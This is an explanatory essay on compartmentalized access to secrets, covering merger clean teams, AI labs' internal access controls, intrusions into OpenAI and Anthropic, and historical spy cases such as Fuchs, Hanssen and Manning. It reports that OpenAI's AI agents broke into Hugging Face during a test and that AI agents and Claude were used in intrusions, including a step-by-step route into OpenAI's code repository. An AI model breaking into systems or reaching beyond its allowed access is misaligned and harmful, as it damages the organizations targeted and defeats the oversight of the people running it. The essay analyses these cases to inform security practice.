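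The seller puts its documents in a data room, usually a restricted website. FTC staff advise sellers to share little at first, when there may be many bidders, and more detail later, with fewer bidders and stronger safeguards. They also advise sellers to block downloading and emailing, and to check whether a bidder could work out something confidential by combining several harmless documents.

The team then turns the raw data into a summary. In this invented example, the seller's inhaler has five large buyers:

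| Buyer | Packs sold in a year | Price per pack | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | $52 | $2,080,000 |
| B | 25,000 | $61 | $1,525,000 |
| C | 15,000 | $70 | $1,050,000 |
| D | 12,000 | $75 | $900,000 |
| E | 8,000 | $80 | $640,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | $61.95 on average | $6,195,000 |

The clean team might report that the inhaler sold about 100,000 packs for about $6.2 million. An executive can use those totals to value the business but can't tell from them that buyer E pays $80 while buyer A pays $52. Because there are only five buyers, a cautious lawyer might also ask for older figures or a range.

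Suppose a second report gives exact totals for the four largest buyers, 92,000 packs and $5,555,000. Subtracting these from the exact totals in the table leaves 8,000 packs and $640,000, so buyer E pays $80 a pack, a price that neither report states. If the team rounds both revenue figures to the nearest $100,000, the same subtraction shows only that buyer E pays between about $63 and $88. Somebody therefore has to compare each new summary with the earlier ones.

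Lawyers do the last check before a summary goes to the wider business. Jones Day's *FTC Warns Parties on Information Exchanges* (2018) advises them to review the reports with the clean team and redact anything still too specific.

If the deal fails, members must destroy the files, and FTC staff suggest requiring them to destroy their own analyses too. Members will still remember what they read, so some agreements include a cooling-off period. The *Clean Team Agreement* for the takeover of Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment company, bars the bidders' team members from the day-to-day running of any competing business for a set period. Members who already make decisions about pricing, marketing or research in areas where the companies compete must temporarily stop making those decisions.

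### Clean teams and defense compartments

A clean team has a named roster, a signed agreement and a controlled place to read documents, much like a special access program. But its restrictions end when the deal closes, or after the cooling-off period if it doesn't, whereas a defense engineer's secrecy agreement binds her until the government releases her in writing. The restrictions also cover only particular facts about one transaction, not the members' other work.

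The biggest difference between a clean team and a defense program is that the clean team exists to produce a sanitized summary for people outside it. A defense program may brief outsiders, but its main product stays with the people who work on it. The summary works in a merger because executives, unlike many researchers, can say in advance what they need to know, such as how much a product line earns.

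### What a breach can cost

In January 2025 three American oil producers, XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy, agreed to pay $5.6 million to settle gun-jumping charges. Gibson Dunn (2025) called the settlement a record. XCL and Verdun were jointly responsible for half, and EP, the company that gave up its information and independence, was responsible for the other half. A few months earlier the Justice Department had settled gun-jumping allegations against Legends Hospitality for $3.5 million.

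According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Imposes Record $5.6 Million Civil Penalty to Settle Gun-Jumping Charges* (2025), the FTC alleged that EP gave XCL "unfettered" access to competitively sensitive information and that Verdun reviewed and approved many of EP's ordinary expenses before the deal closed. The penalty covered both, so it doesn't show what the fine for information sharing alone would have been.

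## What AI researchers can see and how labs have narrowed it

Weapons programs and drug companies usually decide who may see information before sharing it. AI labs have mostly let new researchers read nearly all the technical work and restricted particular projects when managers saw a reason to. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against making access the default, but it suited the research. Labs have narrowed access unevenly since 2023, and much of what outsiders know about this comes from anonymous sources.

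### Shared code, chat and computers

*Reflections on OpenAI*, published on calv.info, is a rare first-hand account from inside a lab, written by an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025. He and his colleagues worked in a giant monorepo, a single repository that holds most of a company's projects. They communicated almost entirely on Slack, a workplace chat program, and he received about ten emails in his time there. When he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Researchers chose their own problems, started with small experiments, and fed the promising ones into a bigger training run.

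Open access helps at each of those stages. A training run needs code that loads the data, spreads the model over thousands of processors (GPUs) and saves its progress. Someone with an idea about one part wants to change that part and borrow the rest.

She also needs something to compare her result with. Suppose her change lowers the model's error by 2 percent. If another team switched to cleaner data last month, the improvement may come from the data. To check, she needs access to the logs of the other team's runs, which record settings, data and error.

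When a large run goes wrong, the cause may be in the data, the algorithm or a faulty machine, and each may belong to a different team. Whoever investigates has to read other people's code, often in a hurry. The engineer compared a big run to building a giant distributed computer system, with strange failures that staff had to track down themselves.

Labs also run experiments on shared clusters of GPUs, because the chips are too expensive to leave idle. Researchers without access to a project's code can still learn a little about it from the cluster. For example, a list of running jobs may show that the project has suddenly received thousands of chips.

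Openness let teams at OpenAI reuse each other's code, but they still duplicated work. One engineer there saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues, and three or four prototypes of the coding tool that became Codex. He attributed the duplicated code to the lack of a central planning committee, which left decisions to whichever team did the work. So some of the duplication in a compartmentalized lab would happen even without compartments.

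Even then, the company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than most things. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarizes the company's June 2024 description of its research computers. Researchers got time-limited access through a tool called AccessManager, and more than one person had to approve access to the weights of an unreleased model.

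### Google's case for one repository

The best-known defense of the monorepo came from Google, years before the current labs took shape. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) described a repository that 95 percent of the company's software developers used. It contained about two billion lines of code, and more than 25,000 developers made some 16,000 changes on a typical workday.

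Their main argument concerns code that depends on other code. If a program uses two components that need different versions of the same library, it may be impossible to build. A single repository has only one current version of the library, and an engineer who changes it can update every program that uses it in the same step. Teams can also merge or hand over a project without moving its code, and nobody has to decide where one repository should end and another begin.

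Most Google developers could read almost any file and propose a change to it, but each directory had owners who decided whether to accept the change. Access to a small set of highly confidential files was more limited, and Potvin and Levenberg mention business-critical algorithms as something that might be restricted this way. Piper, a system Google built itself, could restrict access to individual files and logged every read and edit. If someone added sensitive data by mistake, administrators could remove the file and check who had opened it.

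This evidence comes from one company's engineers describing their own experience, without a comparison to a similar company that used many repositories. Potvin and Levenberg also did not recommend a monorepo to organizations whose groups hide large parts of their code from each other. A lab that restricts more and more of its projects is becoming that kind of organization.

Many companies have adopted the monorepo without Google's controls, which let an administrator restrict access to a single file without restricting the files around it. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub, the code-hosting service OpenAI uses, sets read permissions for a whole repository. A company can require a directory's owners to approve changes to it, but it can't stop someone with access to the repository from reading that directory.

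Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that monorepos are not dangerous in themselves. He worried about how much a single account can reach, especially now that AI coding agents can search a large codebase far faster than a human intruder. He would hesitate to put two pieces of code in the same repository if they need different levels of trust. This is sound advice, but it is hard to sort code by trust level in a training system where every part affects the others.

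### Anthropic's compute multipliers

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an early attempt at compartments. Anthropic had found changes to its models' design that made training more efficient, which it called compute multipliers because they had the same effect as buying more computers. He said that over the previous few months the company had limited knowledge of each multiplier to the people who needed it. As he described it, a very small number of people could leak all of them, and a larger number could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work.

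A simple calculation supports this approach. Suppose a lab has 12 multipliers with independent effects, each of which makes training 1.3 times as efficient. A rival that learned only one would get 30 percent more out of its computers, while a rival that learned all 12 would get about 23 times as much (1.3 to the 12th power). Real improvements overlap, so the gap would be smaller but still large.

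The final training run combines the multipliers, so the leads who put it together know most or all of them. In the example, an intruder gets a twelfth of the list by taking over an ordinary researcher's account but may get all of it by taking over a lead's. The lab therefore has to protect the leads' accounts much more carefully than everyone else's.

Amodei said that some of these secrets amount to a one-line equation, so limiting how many people know them is probably the best protection. He was confident that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knew every secret would have both a leaker and a spy. He also conceded that a government that made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority would succeed.

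Amodei spoke on the record about his own company, so his account is better evidence than most in this area. But he refused to give details in case they helped an attacker, and he had an interest in making the measures sound effective. Anthropic was also much smaller then, and a rule that works when a few dozen people do the core research may be hard to keep up in a company of thousands.

### The o1 tent and OpenAI's 2025 clampdown

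In 2024 OpenAI was developing o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, under the code name Strawberry. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had "tented" the project. Only staff on the project's list could see its code and data, according to a summary in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). McKay wrote in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that they could discuss o1 in shared parts of the office only with colleagues on the same list.

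The newspaper's sources were unnamed people close to the company. One of them said that at first "you either had everything or nothing". Later, OpenAI gave more people access to only the parts they needed. Some accounts describe this as a loosening, but it could equally be a finer division. The company apparently began with one large compartment and then split it, much as the Pentagon divides an umbrella program into compartments and sub-compartments. If so, the number of people with some access grew while the number with full access fell.

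According to McKay, the wider tightening began in the summer of 2024. It sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025. OpenAI said DeepSeek had built it by improperly copying OpenAI's own model. The new measures included fingerprint scans at some doors, computers with no internet connection for the most sensitive technology, and a rule that internal systems could not reach the internet without explicit approval. The last rule denies access by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised.

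An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was investing heavily in security and privacy, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. OpenAI denied that it was reacting to any particular incident, but a person close to its security team said DeepSeek had prompted the company to be "much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

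If DeepSeek was the trigger, tenting was an odd response. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A rival can do this by sending questions to a public product, so limiting which OpenAI researchers can read each other's code doesn't prevent it. Tenting helps protect against an insider or intruder taking the method itself. The episode may have made managers more worried about theft of every kind.

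Some of the coverage also overstated how complete the change was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could now access only projects they had specific clearance for. But the engineer who left OpenAI that summer described a giant shared repository and company life on Slack, and later reports make a complete separation look even less likely.

The same sources said the restrictions made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. That is believable, but none of them said how long the delay was, and people who dislike a new rule are more likely to talk to a reporter about it.

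Much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By 2016, Google could restrict access to individual files in its repository, which allowed it to close off a project without moving it. It is unknown how many of its AI files Google restricts. Its limits did not stop Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, from stealing confidential AI files, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Meta and xAI have published nothing comparable on who can read their training code. Any comparison of the labs therefore relies on evidence from two companies, both of which have had unusual press attention.

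### What OpenAI's staff could still read

In November 2026, a few weeks after federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recorder in a conference room, Reuters published an investigation of the company's security, which The Indian Express carried. Five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Most of the code was in a single repository, and much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's disorder may once have put off some thieves, but AI agents can now sort through it.

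OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not hold all of its code or critical model details such as the weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

The accounts are compatible if OpenAI restricts access to a few projects and keeps a very large shared area open to everyone who writes code. The five people were talking about most of the code, and OpenAI was talking about the most sensitive part. The departing engineer's account supports this, since he mentioned both the shared repository and the separate Slack permissions.

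The disagreement is over how valuable the shared area is. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the monorepo holds the algorithmic secrets that make its models faster and more efficient, though probably not the weights, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. OpenAI's statement clearly excludes the weights, but whether it also excludes training methods depends on which details the company regards as critical.

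Outsiders can reasonably conclude that broad read access existed alongside a restricted tier, but they can't tell how much of the valuable method is in each. A board member or government auditor could find out by listing the techniques behind the newest model, asking which repository holds each one, and counting the people who can open it.

Reuters reported that several employees had complained for years and that some thought managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders could not give up speed for security while competition was so intense. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments. Reuters also noted a deliberate reason for leaving access open, which is that both OpenAI and Anthropic have wanted an open research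 culture because it attracts staff and helps produce new ideas.

### Intrusions through shared systems

At least three times since 2023, outsiders have broken into the systems that lab staff use to share their work. Nobody has reported that any of them reached model weights. This is some evidence that the stricter controls on weights work, although two of the three intruders were security researchers who did not intend to steal anything.

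The first took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in 2023. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This means that staff had been discussing GPT-4 where every employee could read it, so an intruder needed no special account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a memo that year warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members after the break-in, three people told Reuters.

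In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, got into OpenAI's monorepo in less than 72 hours. Their route began far from any research system:

1. They found a flaw in the way Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum, processed uploaded images. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they used it to take control of the forum's server.
2. The server held digital tokens from people who had signed in with their OpenAI accounts. Because of a separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system, the same tokens also worked on ChatGPT.
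3. Some tokens belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex to the company's GitHub, so the researchers could reach the monorepo through that account.
4. They proposed a harmless edit to a documentation file as proof, and then stopped.

The researchers said they had avoided reading source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about its private repositories and of code changes. The company fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report. Compartments would not have prevented the first three steps, which happened outside the research systems, but they would have determined how much the employee's account could open at the end. Hacktron thought that accounts like this could also have given access to Slack and email, so splitting up the code alone would have left discussions of that code exposed.

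According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), other outside researchers said they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI staff's internal messages, and other flaws that would have exposed the company's code. They said OpenAI at first ignored them.

By then OpenAI was dealing with a worse incident. Earlier in July, its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company put a quarter of its production engineers on defense and found and fixed "a number of serious issues". OpenAI also used AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended links between systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). That search matters for access rules because the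 Hacktron route consisted largely of links nobody had meant to create.

In October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a security startup whose founders had worked for the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, tried for a few days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then sent AI agents against the outside business software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and they got in within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* lists meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages among what they reached. Staff discussed the company's most advanced models in some of those messages, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report.

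Anthropic said Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and no source code or weights. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it shut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting flaws. Cathedral sells security services to federal agencies, so it gains from an alarming result. But Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

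Anthropic has said since 2023 that it limits who knows each important technique. It is not public whether any of the messages described such a technique. If any did, limiting who knew it would have helped little, because ordinary office software could open the system that carried the conversation. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a second-hand account, reports that an Anthropic developer who resigned in September had already criticized the company for discussing critical work on Slack.

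In early November, OpenAI announced another round of internal security work in partnership with Cathedral and raised its maximum reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000, according to a company post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

### The nationality wall of June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government, rather than a lab, decided which researchers could use two AI models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there much like shipping it abroad. A foreign person is generally anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee.

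Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also barred its own foreign employees from them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access.

Unlike need-to-know rules or clearances, the June letter took no account of a person's task or record. A foreign researcher who had spent months testing Fable 5 lost access, while an American colleague with no reason to use the model could keep it. The letter also divided teams, so two members of a group of six might no longer have been able to run the model the group was studying.

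The decision covered only those two models, and the government could send a similar letter about another. The Information reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at US labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had taken a different approach, offering AI companies government help with vetting their staff.

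The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire favors vetting and gives a reason to take the legal risk seriously even without another letter. A researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help build a chemical weapon may receive an answer that is itself export-controlled, so the lab could break the law by assigning the test to the wrong employee. The commentary calls for the government to publish clear, risk-based rules for such roles. Such rules would at least let a lab decide who can do a sensitive job before the work begins, instead of removing people in the middle of it.

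## Estimating how much damage compartments prevent

Nobody has measured how much theft compartments prevent. A proper test would need two similar organizations with similar secrets and enemies, one divided into compartments and the other open, and no agency or company has run such a test. Prevented thefts also leave no record. If a disloyal engineer finds a folder locked and gives up, there is no loss to investigate, and often nobody knows that he tried.

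The public cases are also a skewed sample, because someone had to catch the insider first. In August 1950 AFSA, the code-breaking agency that preceded the National Security Agency, reported in a secret memo that the FBI had arrested every major figure in the Soviet ring that stole atomic bomb secrets (AFSA, 1950). Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed such secrets to the Soviet Union from the Los Alamos laboratory, was still free. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, so a count of arrests leaves him out.

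In each case, the material an insider took beyond what his job required is a rough measure of what compartments could have protected. He would have had the rest even under a strictly enforced need-to-know rule. The measure is probably too high, since a determined thief might have found another way to get some of the extra material.

### Three spies at Los Alamos

The atomic spies are an unusually good comparison because three of them worked at the same laboratory and spied for the same foreign government. The laboratory was Los Alamos, in New Mexico, which designed the bombs for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic program. Its scientists could discuss most of the work with each other.

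Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the weapons center with the British mission in 1944. He did calculations on implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium core squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy judged in 1951 that he had done more damage than any other spy in history, according to Time's *Worse Than Murder*. The article added that he knew all the center's secrets.

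Hall arrived at 18 and worked on experiments. He told Soviet contacts about implosion in late 1944, which let them check one physicist's account against another's. David Greenglass was an Army machinist who helped make molds for the explosives. He passed on sketches of the molds and later a cross-section of the whole bomb, pieced together partly from talk around the laboratory. Physicists who had worked on the bomb later dismissed that drawing as crude.

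Greenglass gave away information further outside his job than Fuchs did, since a machinist doesn't need the layout of the whole weapon. But that information was less useful because he only partly understood it. Fuchs's job required much of what he gave away. No need-to-know rule could have hidden implosion from him, because his job was to calculate how it worked, though tighter compartments might have kept him from learning about parts of the bomb that other groups designed.

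The comparison reflects skill as well as access, since a physicist with Greenglass's access would have stolen more than Greenglass did. The congressional committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two other spies together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. Even if that is right, compartments could have prevented only part of the gain, and nobody can say how much.

### Robert Hanssen and the FBI's case files

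Robert Hanssen, an FBI supervisor who worked mostly in Soviet counterintelligence, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, examined how he had done it. According to its report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), Hanssen handed over about 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes.

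In his last years as a spy, Hanssen took most of his material from Automated Case Support, the database that had held the FBI's investigation files since 1995. Senser (2002), the FBI's new head of security, told senators that Hanssen's "legitimate" permissions let him look around the system for anything useful.

The database did have a form of compartment. An agent could restrict a file to the people working on the case or to the office that opened it, and the system automatically applied one of these limits to some types of case. But many employees, particularly at headquarters, didn't know the restrictions existed. The commission reported that Hanssen had read about 500 files that staff should have restricted more tightly. His rank at headquarters also let him open files that were normally limited to a single field office.

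Information also leaked from restricted files. Staff often typed an unrestricted summary of a restricted document, and Hanssen found these summaries "very revealing". They also attached the same document to more than one file, so a document restricted in the case file could be read in an administrative one. Compartments need to cover copies and summaries as well as originals.

The amount of harm that better compartments would have prevented depends on the period. In 1979 Hanssen was new to the New York office and still on a criminal squad. He spent hours in a closed file room reading Soviet espionage files he had no reason to see, and he identified some of the FBI's most important sources, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). A lock on the room and a short access list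 would have kept him from reading those files.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, was most active from 1985 to 1991. He had learned much of what he sold in those years in the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit, where his job gave him access to the bureau's most sensitive sources. In October 1985 he named two KGB officers secretly working for the FBI, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, and the Soviets executed both. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who also spied for Moscow, had given the KGB the same names four months earlier, so stricter rules at the FBI would probably not have saved them.

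The commission also blamed executions on Hanssen's use of the case database, but the individual executions it describes followed betrayals in the 1970s and 1980s, before the database existed.

Compartments would have helped most between 1999 and 2001. Hanssen was then the FBI's liaison at the State Department, a job that took a few hours a day and gave him little reason to open other agents' files. But he ran thousands of searches and found some of the FBI's most important Russian sources and its most sensitive espionage investigations.

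### New York's unofficial compartment

The closest thing to a controlled comparison came from the FBI's New York office, where intelligence agents generally refused to load certain national security material into the database, although FBI policy required it. Their refusal followed a test in 1995, before the database's launch, when staff gave an MIT intern an ordinary account and he got into a number of restricted files in one afternoon.

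After Hanssen's arrest, the commission found that he had exposed many of the sources run by the Washington office's Russian intelligence units. He had put only two of the New York office's sources at risk. Details of both were in the database because staff at other offices had loaded paper documents that New York sent them.

This evidence is suggestive but has problems. New York may have run fewer sources, and Hanssen worked in the Washington area and knew its programs well. New York's agents also felt that the outcome vindicated them. But it is hard to explain the exposure of the two sources by luck, since the details about both escaped through the one route that New York did not control.

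The agents' caution left the FBI's central record incomplete, and colleagues elsewhere could not find what New York had omitted. Members of the counterespionage units also built private databases that no security staff supervised.

### Sharing after September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FBI agents following leads complained that restrictions kept them out of files that might be relevant. On October 10, with less than a day's notice, managers removed the automatic protection from 19 types of case, including international terrorism investigations. They also lifted most of the limits that individual agents had set, unless an assistant director objected. They did this almost without consulting the FBI's security staff, less than eight months after Hanssen's arrest.

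The 9/11 Commission made a broader argument for sharing in 2004. By early 2000, CIA officers had learned that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put either man on a watchlist until August 2001. Because officials often can't predict who will need a piece of information, the commission urged agencies to replace need-to-know with a culture of "need-to-share".

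As part of this shift, the State Department put diplomatic cables in a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. Military staff could read them over SIPRNet, a Defense Department network for information up to the Secret level. Hundreds of thousands of people could use that network.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, was one of them. Her job was to analyze threats from armed groups around Baghdad, and a supervisor had told the analysts about the cable database. In 2010 she copied about 251,000 cables from embassies around the world and gave them to WikiLeaks, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports. She was an ordinary user, unlike Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira, whose technical jobs gave them unusually wide access.

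Very few of the cables Chelsea Manning took had anything to do with her work. An analyst in Baghdad does not need dispatches from the embassy in Reykjavik. If the State Department had limited each account to relevant regions, or to a few hundred cables a month, she would have taken far fewer, and most analysts would hardly have noticed the limit.

Manning couldn't reach the most sensitive cables because embassy staff chose which cables went into the shared database, and they left out Top Secret cables and those with narrow distribution limits. More than half of the cables Manning took were unclassified, and about 6 percent were Secret. Robert Gates, then Defense Secretary, called the consequences for US foreign policy "fairly modest". He had a reason to reassure allies, but the mix of documents supports his assessment.

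The State Department's restrictions don't explain the whole gap. Manning also had a Top Secret clearance and could use a separate network for more sensitive intelligence, so part of the gap probably came from what she chose to copy. In late 2010 the State Department cut off access to its cable database from SIPRNet, so analysts who had used the database properly lost access too.

### Theft from companies

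CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of insider crime since the early 2000s. In 2011 Andrew Moore and his colleagues there published a study of 48 cases in which insiders stole intellectual property. They worked mainly from court records, press reports and interviews with people involved. Most of the thieves had authorized access to what they took, and many copied it in their last weeks at the company.

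This finding can't show that access limits do little against insiders, although security specialists often quote it as evidence of that. "Authorized" means that the system let the person in, whether or not the job required it. By that definition, Hanssen had authorized access to nearly everything he read in the case database.

The share of thieves with authorized access also says little about whether compartments work. Suppose 100 employees want to steal something, and 60 of them want material from their own jobs while 40 want other teams' material. This table shows what would happen in three invented companies:

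| Company | Thefts | Thefts with authorized access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Compartments that stop 30 of the 40 | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| Compartments that stop all 40 | 60 | 60 | 100% |

The share is the same with no compartments and with perfect ones, even though perfect compartments prevent 40 thefts. To estimate what compartments prevent, researchers would need to know how many thieves took material they didn't need for their work.

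Moore and his colleagues described two types of thief. One works alone and takes material he helped to create, often to use in a new job. The other recruits colleagues, partly because he cannot reach everything he wants by himself. Compartments do little against the lone thief, but they force a recruiter to involve more people, any of whom might report him.

Linwei Ding, who stole AI files from Google, worked on software that helped graphics processors run AI workloads efficiently. Google had authorized him to see confidential information about its data center hardware, its software platform and the AI models that ran on them. In their first indictment, prosecutors accused him of copying more than 500 confidential files, some of which covered TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself. Ding's job probably required some of this material, but it is hard to see why he needed the detailed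 chip designs. Narrower access would have made the theft smaller but would not have prevented it.

Yuan Li, a research chemist at the drug company Sanofi, pleaded guilty in 2012 to stealing trade secrets. She had copied the structures of unpublished compounds from an internal database and offered compounds for sale through a company she half owned. Restricting database access by project would have stopped her from copying any structures from other teams' projects, but not those from her own.

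### A model of cells and hubs

The cases don't show whether secrets are safer divided among small groups or held by a few people. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models this choice mathematically for organizations such as terrorist groups and the Mafia.

Each member of the organization has damaging information about himself, such as his whereabouts. Cooperating helps the whole group, but each member would do better individually by slacking, so he is tempted to stop. If he tells a colleague his secret, the colleague can punish him for slacking, which keeps him cooperating. But if the police catch the colleague, they also catch the member who shared his secret.

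Someone hiding from the police escapes only if they catch neither him nor anyone who could lead them to him. His chance of capture is therefore one minus the product of the chances that he and each of those people avoid direct capture. If he and his one confidant each face a 1/4 chance of direct capture, his total risk rises from 1/4 to 1 − (3/4 × 3/4), or 7/16.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate the choice with four members, A, B, C and D. The organization gains 1 for each member who confides in someone and loses 2 for each member the police catch. A and B each have a one-in-four chance of direct capture, while C and D each have a higher chance, β.

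A and B should always confide in each other, because each link costs 3/8 in extra risk and brings a gain of 1. C could exchange secrets with D, which costs 2β(1 − β) per member. Or C could confide in A or B, which costs 7/8 × (1 − β), because the police could then reach C by catching either of them. With some sample values of β, the costs are:

| Risk to C and D (β) | Cost if C confides in D | Cost if C confides in A or B | Cheaper arrangement |
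|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.61 | Two separate pairs |
| 0.4375 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Equal |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | A and B as a hub |

Small isolated cells are best when everyone faces a similar risk of being caught. If some members are much more likely to be caught than others, the organization should give its secrets only to the safest members. A high-risk member loses little by confiding in a safer one, since the police will probably catch the high-risk member anyway.

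Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider police who look for criminal activity, so a member who does nothing illegal runs no direct risk. The best structure for the four members is then a single hub who knows everyone's secrets and takes no part in the crimes. This structure is worth 3 to the organization, compared with 1/2 for two pairs.

The model might apply to Anthropic's compute multipliers, where the leads who combine the techniques form a hub. This arrangement makes sense only if the leads are harder to compromise than other researchers. But spies choose whom to target, and a person who knows everything is the most attractive choice. If the extra attention makes the leads easier to compromise than their colleagues, separate cells are better under the model.

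Baccara and Bar-Isaac note that companies face a similar choice when rivals might hire away well-informed staff. But in their model, sharing information helps only through the threat of punishment, and nobody gets a better idea from a colleague's result. The model is therefore a better guide to the risks of sharing than to its benefits in a research lab.

### Whether compartments protect the thief

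The model also leaves out the possibility that sharing helps catch insiders. Colleagues who can see each other's work may notice that someone is asking odd questions or copying too much, and a closed compartment has fewer people who could notice. Evidence about an insider may also be split between separate organizations, so that neither sees all of it.

Fuchs's case at Los Alamos offers little support for the idea that openness exposes spies. He discussed the bomb with colleagues for almost two years without raising serious suspicion. According to Time, his name also appeared in a notebook among the papers of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, but nobody made the connection for a long time. AFSA dates his identification to August 1949, after American codebreakers had recovered Soviet messages from 1944. One drew on a scientific paper he had written, which narrowed the search.

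The inspector general found that some of Hanssen's colleagues knew he could not be trusted with highly sensitive information and informally tried to restrict his access. A supervisor heard about one serious breach but did not record it. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, but the supervisor who heard about it dismissed his concerns. Openness gave colleagues a chance to spot Hanssen, but the FBI had no reliable way to collect and act on what they saw.

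Loose access also hindered the investigators. After the FBI learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov, six investigators tried to find out who had betrayed them. They could not establish who at the FBI had seen the two men's files, so they did not investigate any FBI employee who knew about the men. A later joint team with the CIA was able to list 40 CIA employees who had access to the operations lost in 1985 and 1986, including Ames. The team's report did not single him out, despite strong evidence against him, and it contained no comparable list for the FBI.

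The argument that compartments protect spies is stronger for compartments between organizations. The FBI did not keep the CIA informed about espionage cases that did not involve CIA staff, and the inspector general concluded that this undermined the search for Hanssen. FBI investigators spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, and CIA staff could not effectively check their work because they were not equal partners. FBI officials also did not tell the Justice Department about weaknesses in the evidence.

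But sharing the investigation more widely inside the FBI would have been a mistake. In spring 1999 Hanssen found the investigation in the case database, because staff had loaded documents that the FBI meant to keep out. Within a day he learned the CIA suspect's name, and he decided to warn the KGB. He also regularly searched for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The database logged these searches, but nobody routinely reviewed the logs.

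For some counterintelligence cases, the system could also notify the agent in charge when a user without access searched for a restricted file, while showing the user no sign that the file existed. It sent no notice for files that agents had left unrestricted, which included much of what Hanssen read.

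## Estimating the cost in research output

Compartments slow research as well as theft, and the lost research is about as hard to measure as the prevented theft. Economists have measured a related effect, the change in later research when a government or company restricts who may use a result. Most of them studied barriers between organizations, so their figures only partly apply to barriers between teams in one company.

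### How walls slow research

Teams that cannot see each other's work sometimes repeat it. This loss is the easiest to count, because someone with access to both projects can compare their experiments afterwards. The count should leave out repetition that would have happened without compartments. OpenAI's engineers, for example, duplicated work even while they could read each other's code. Some repetition is also useful, because a second team that gets the same result independently has checked the first.

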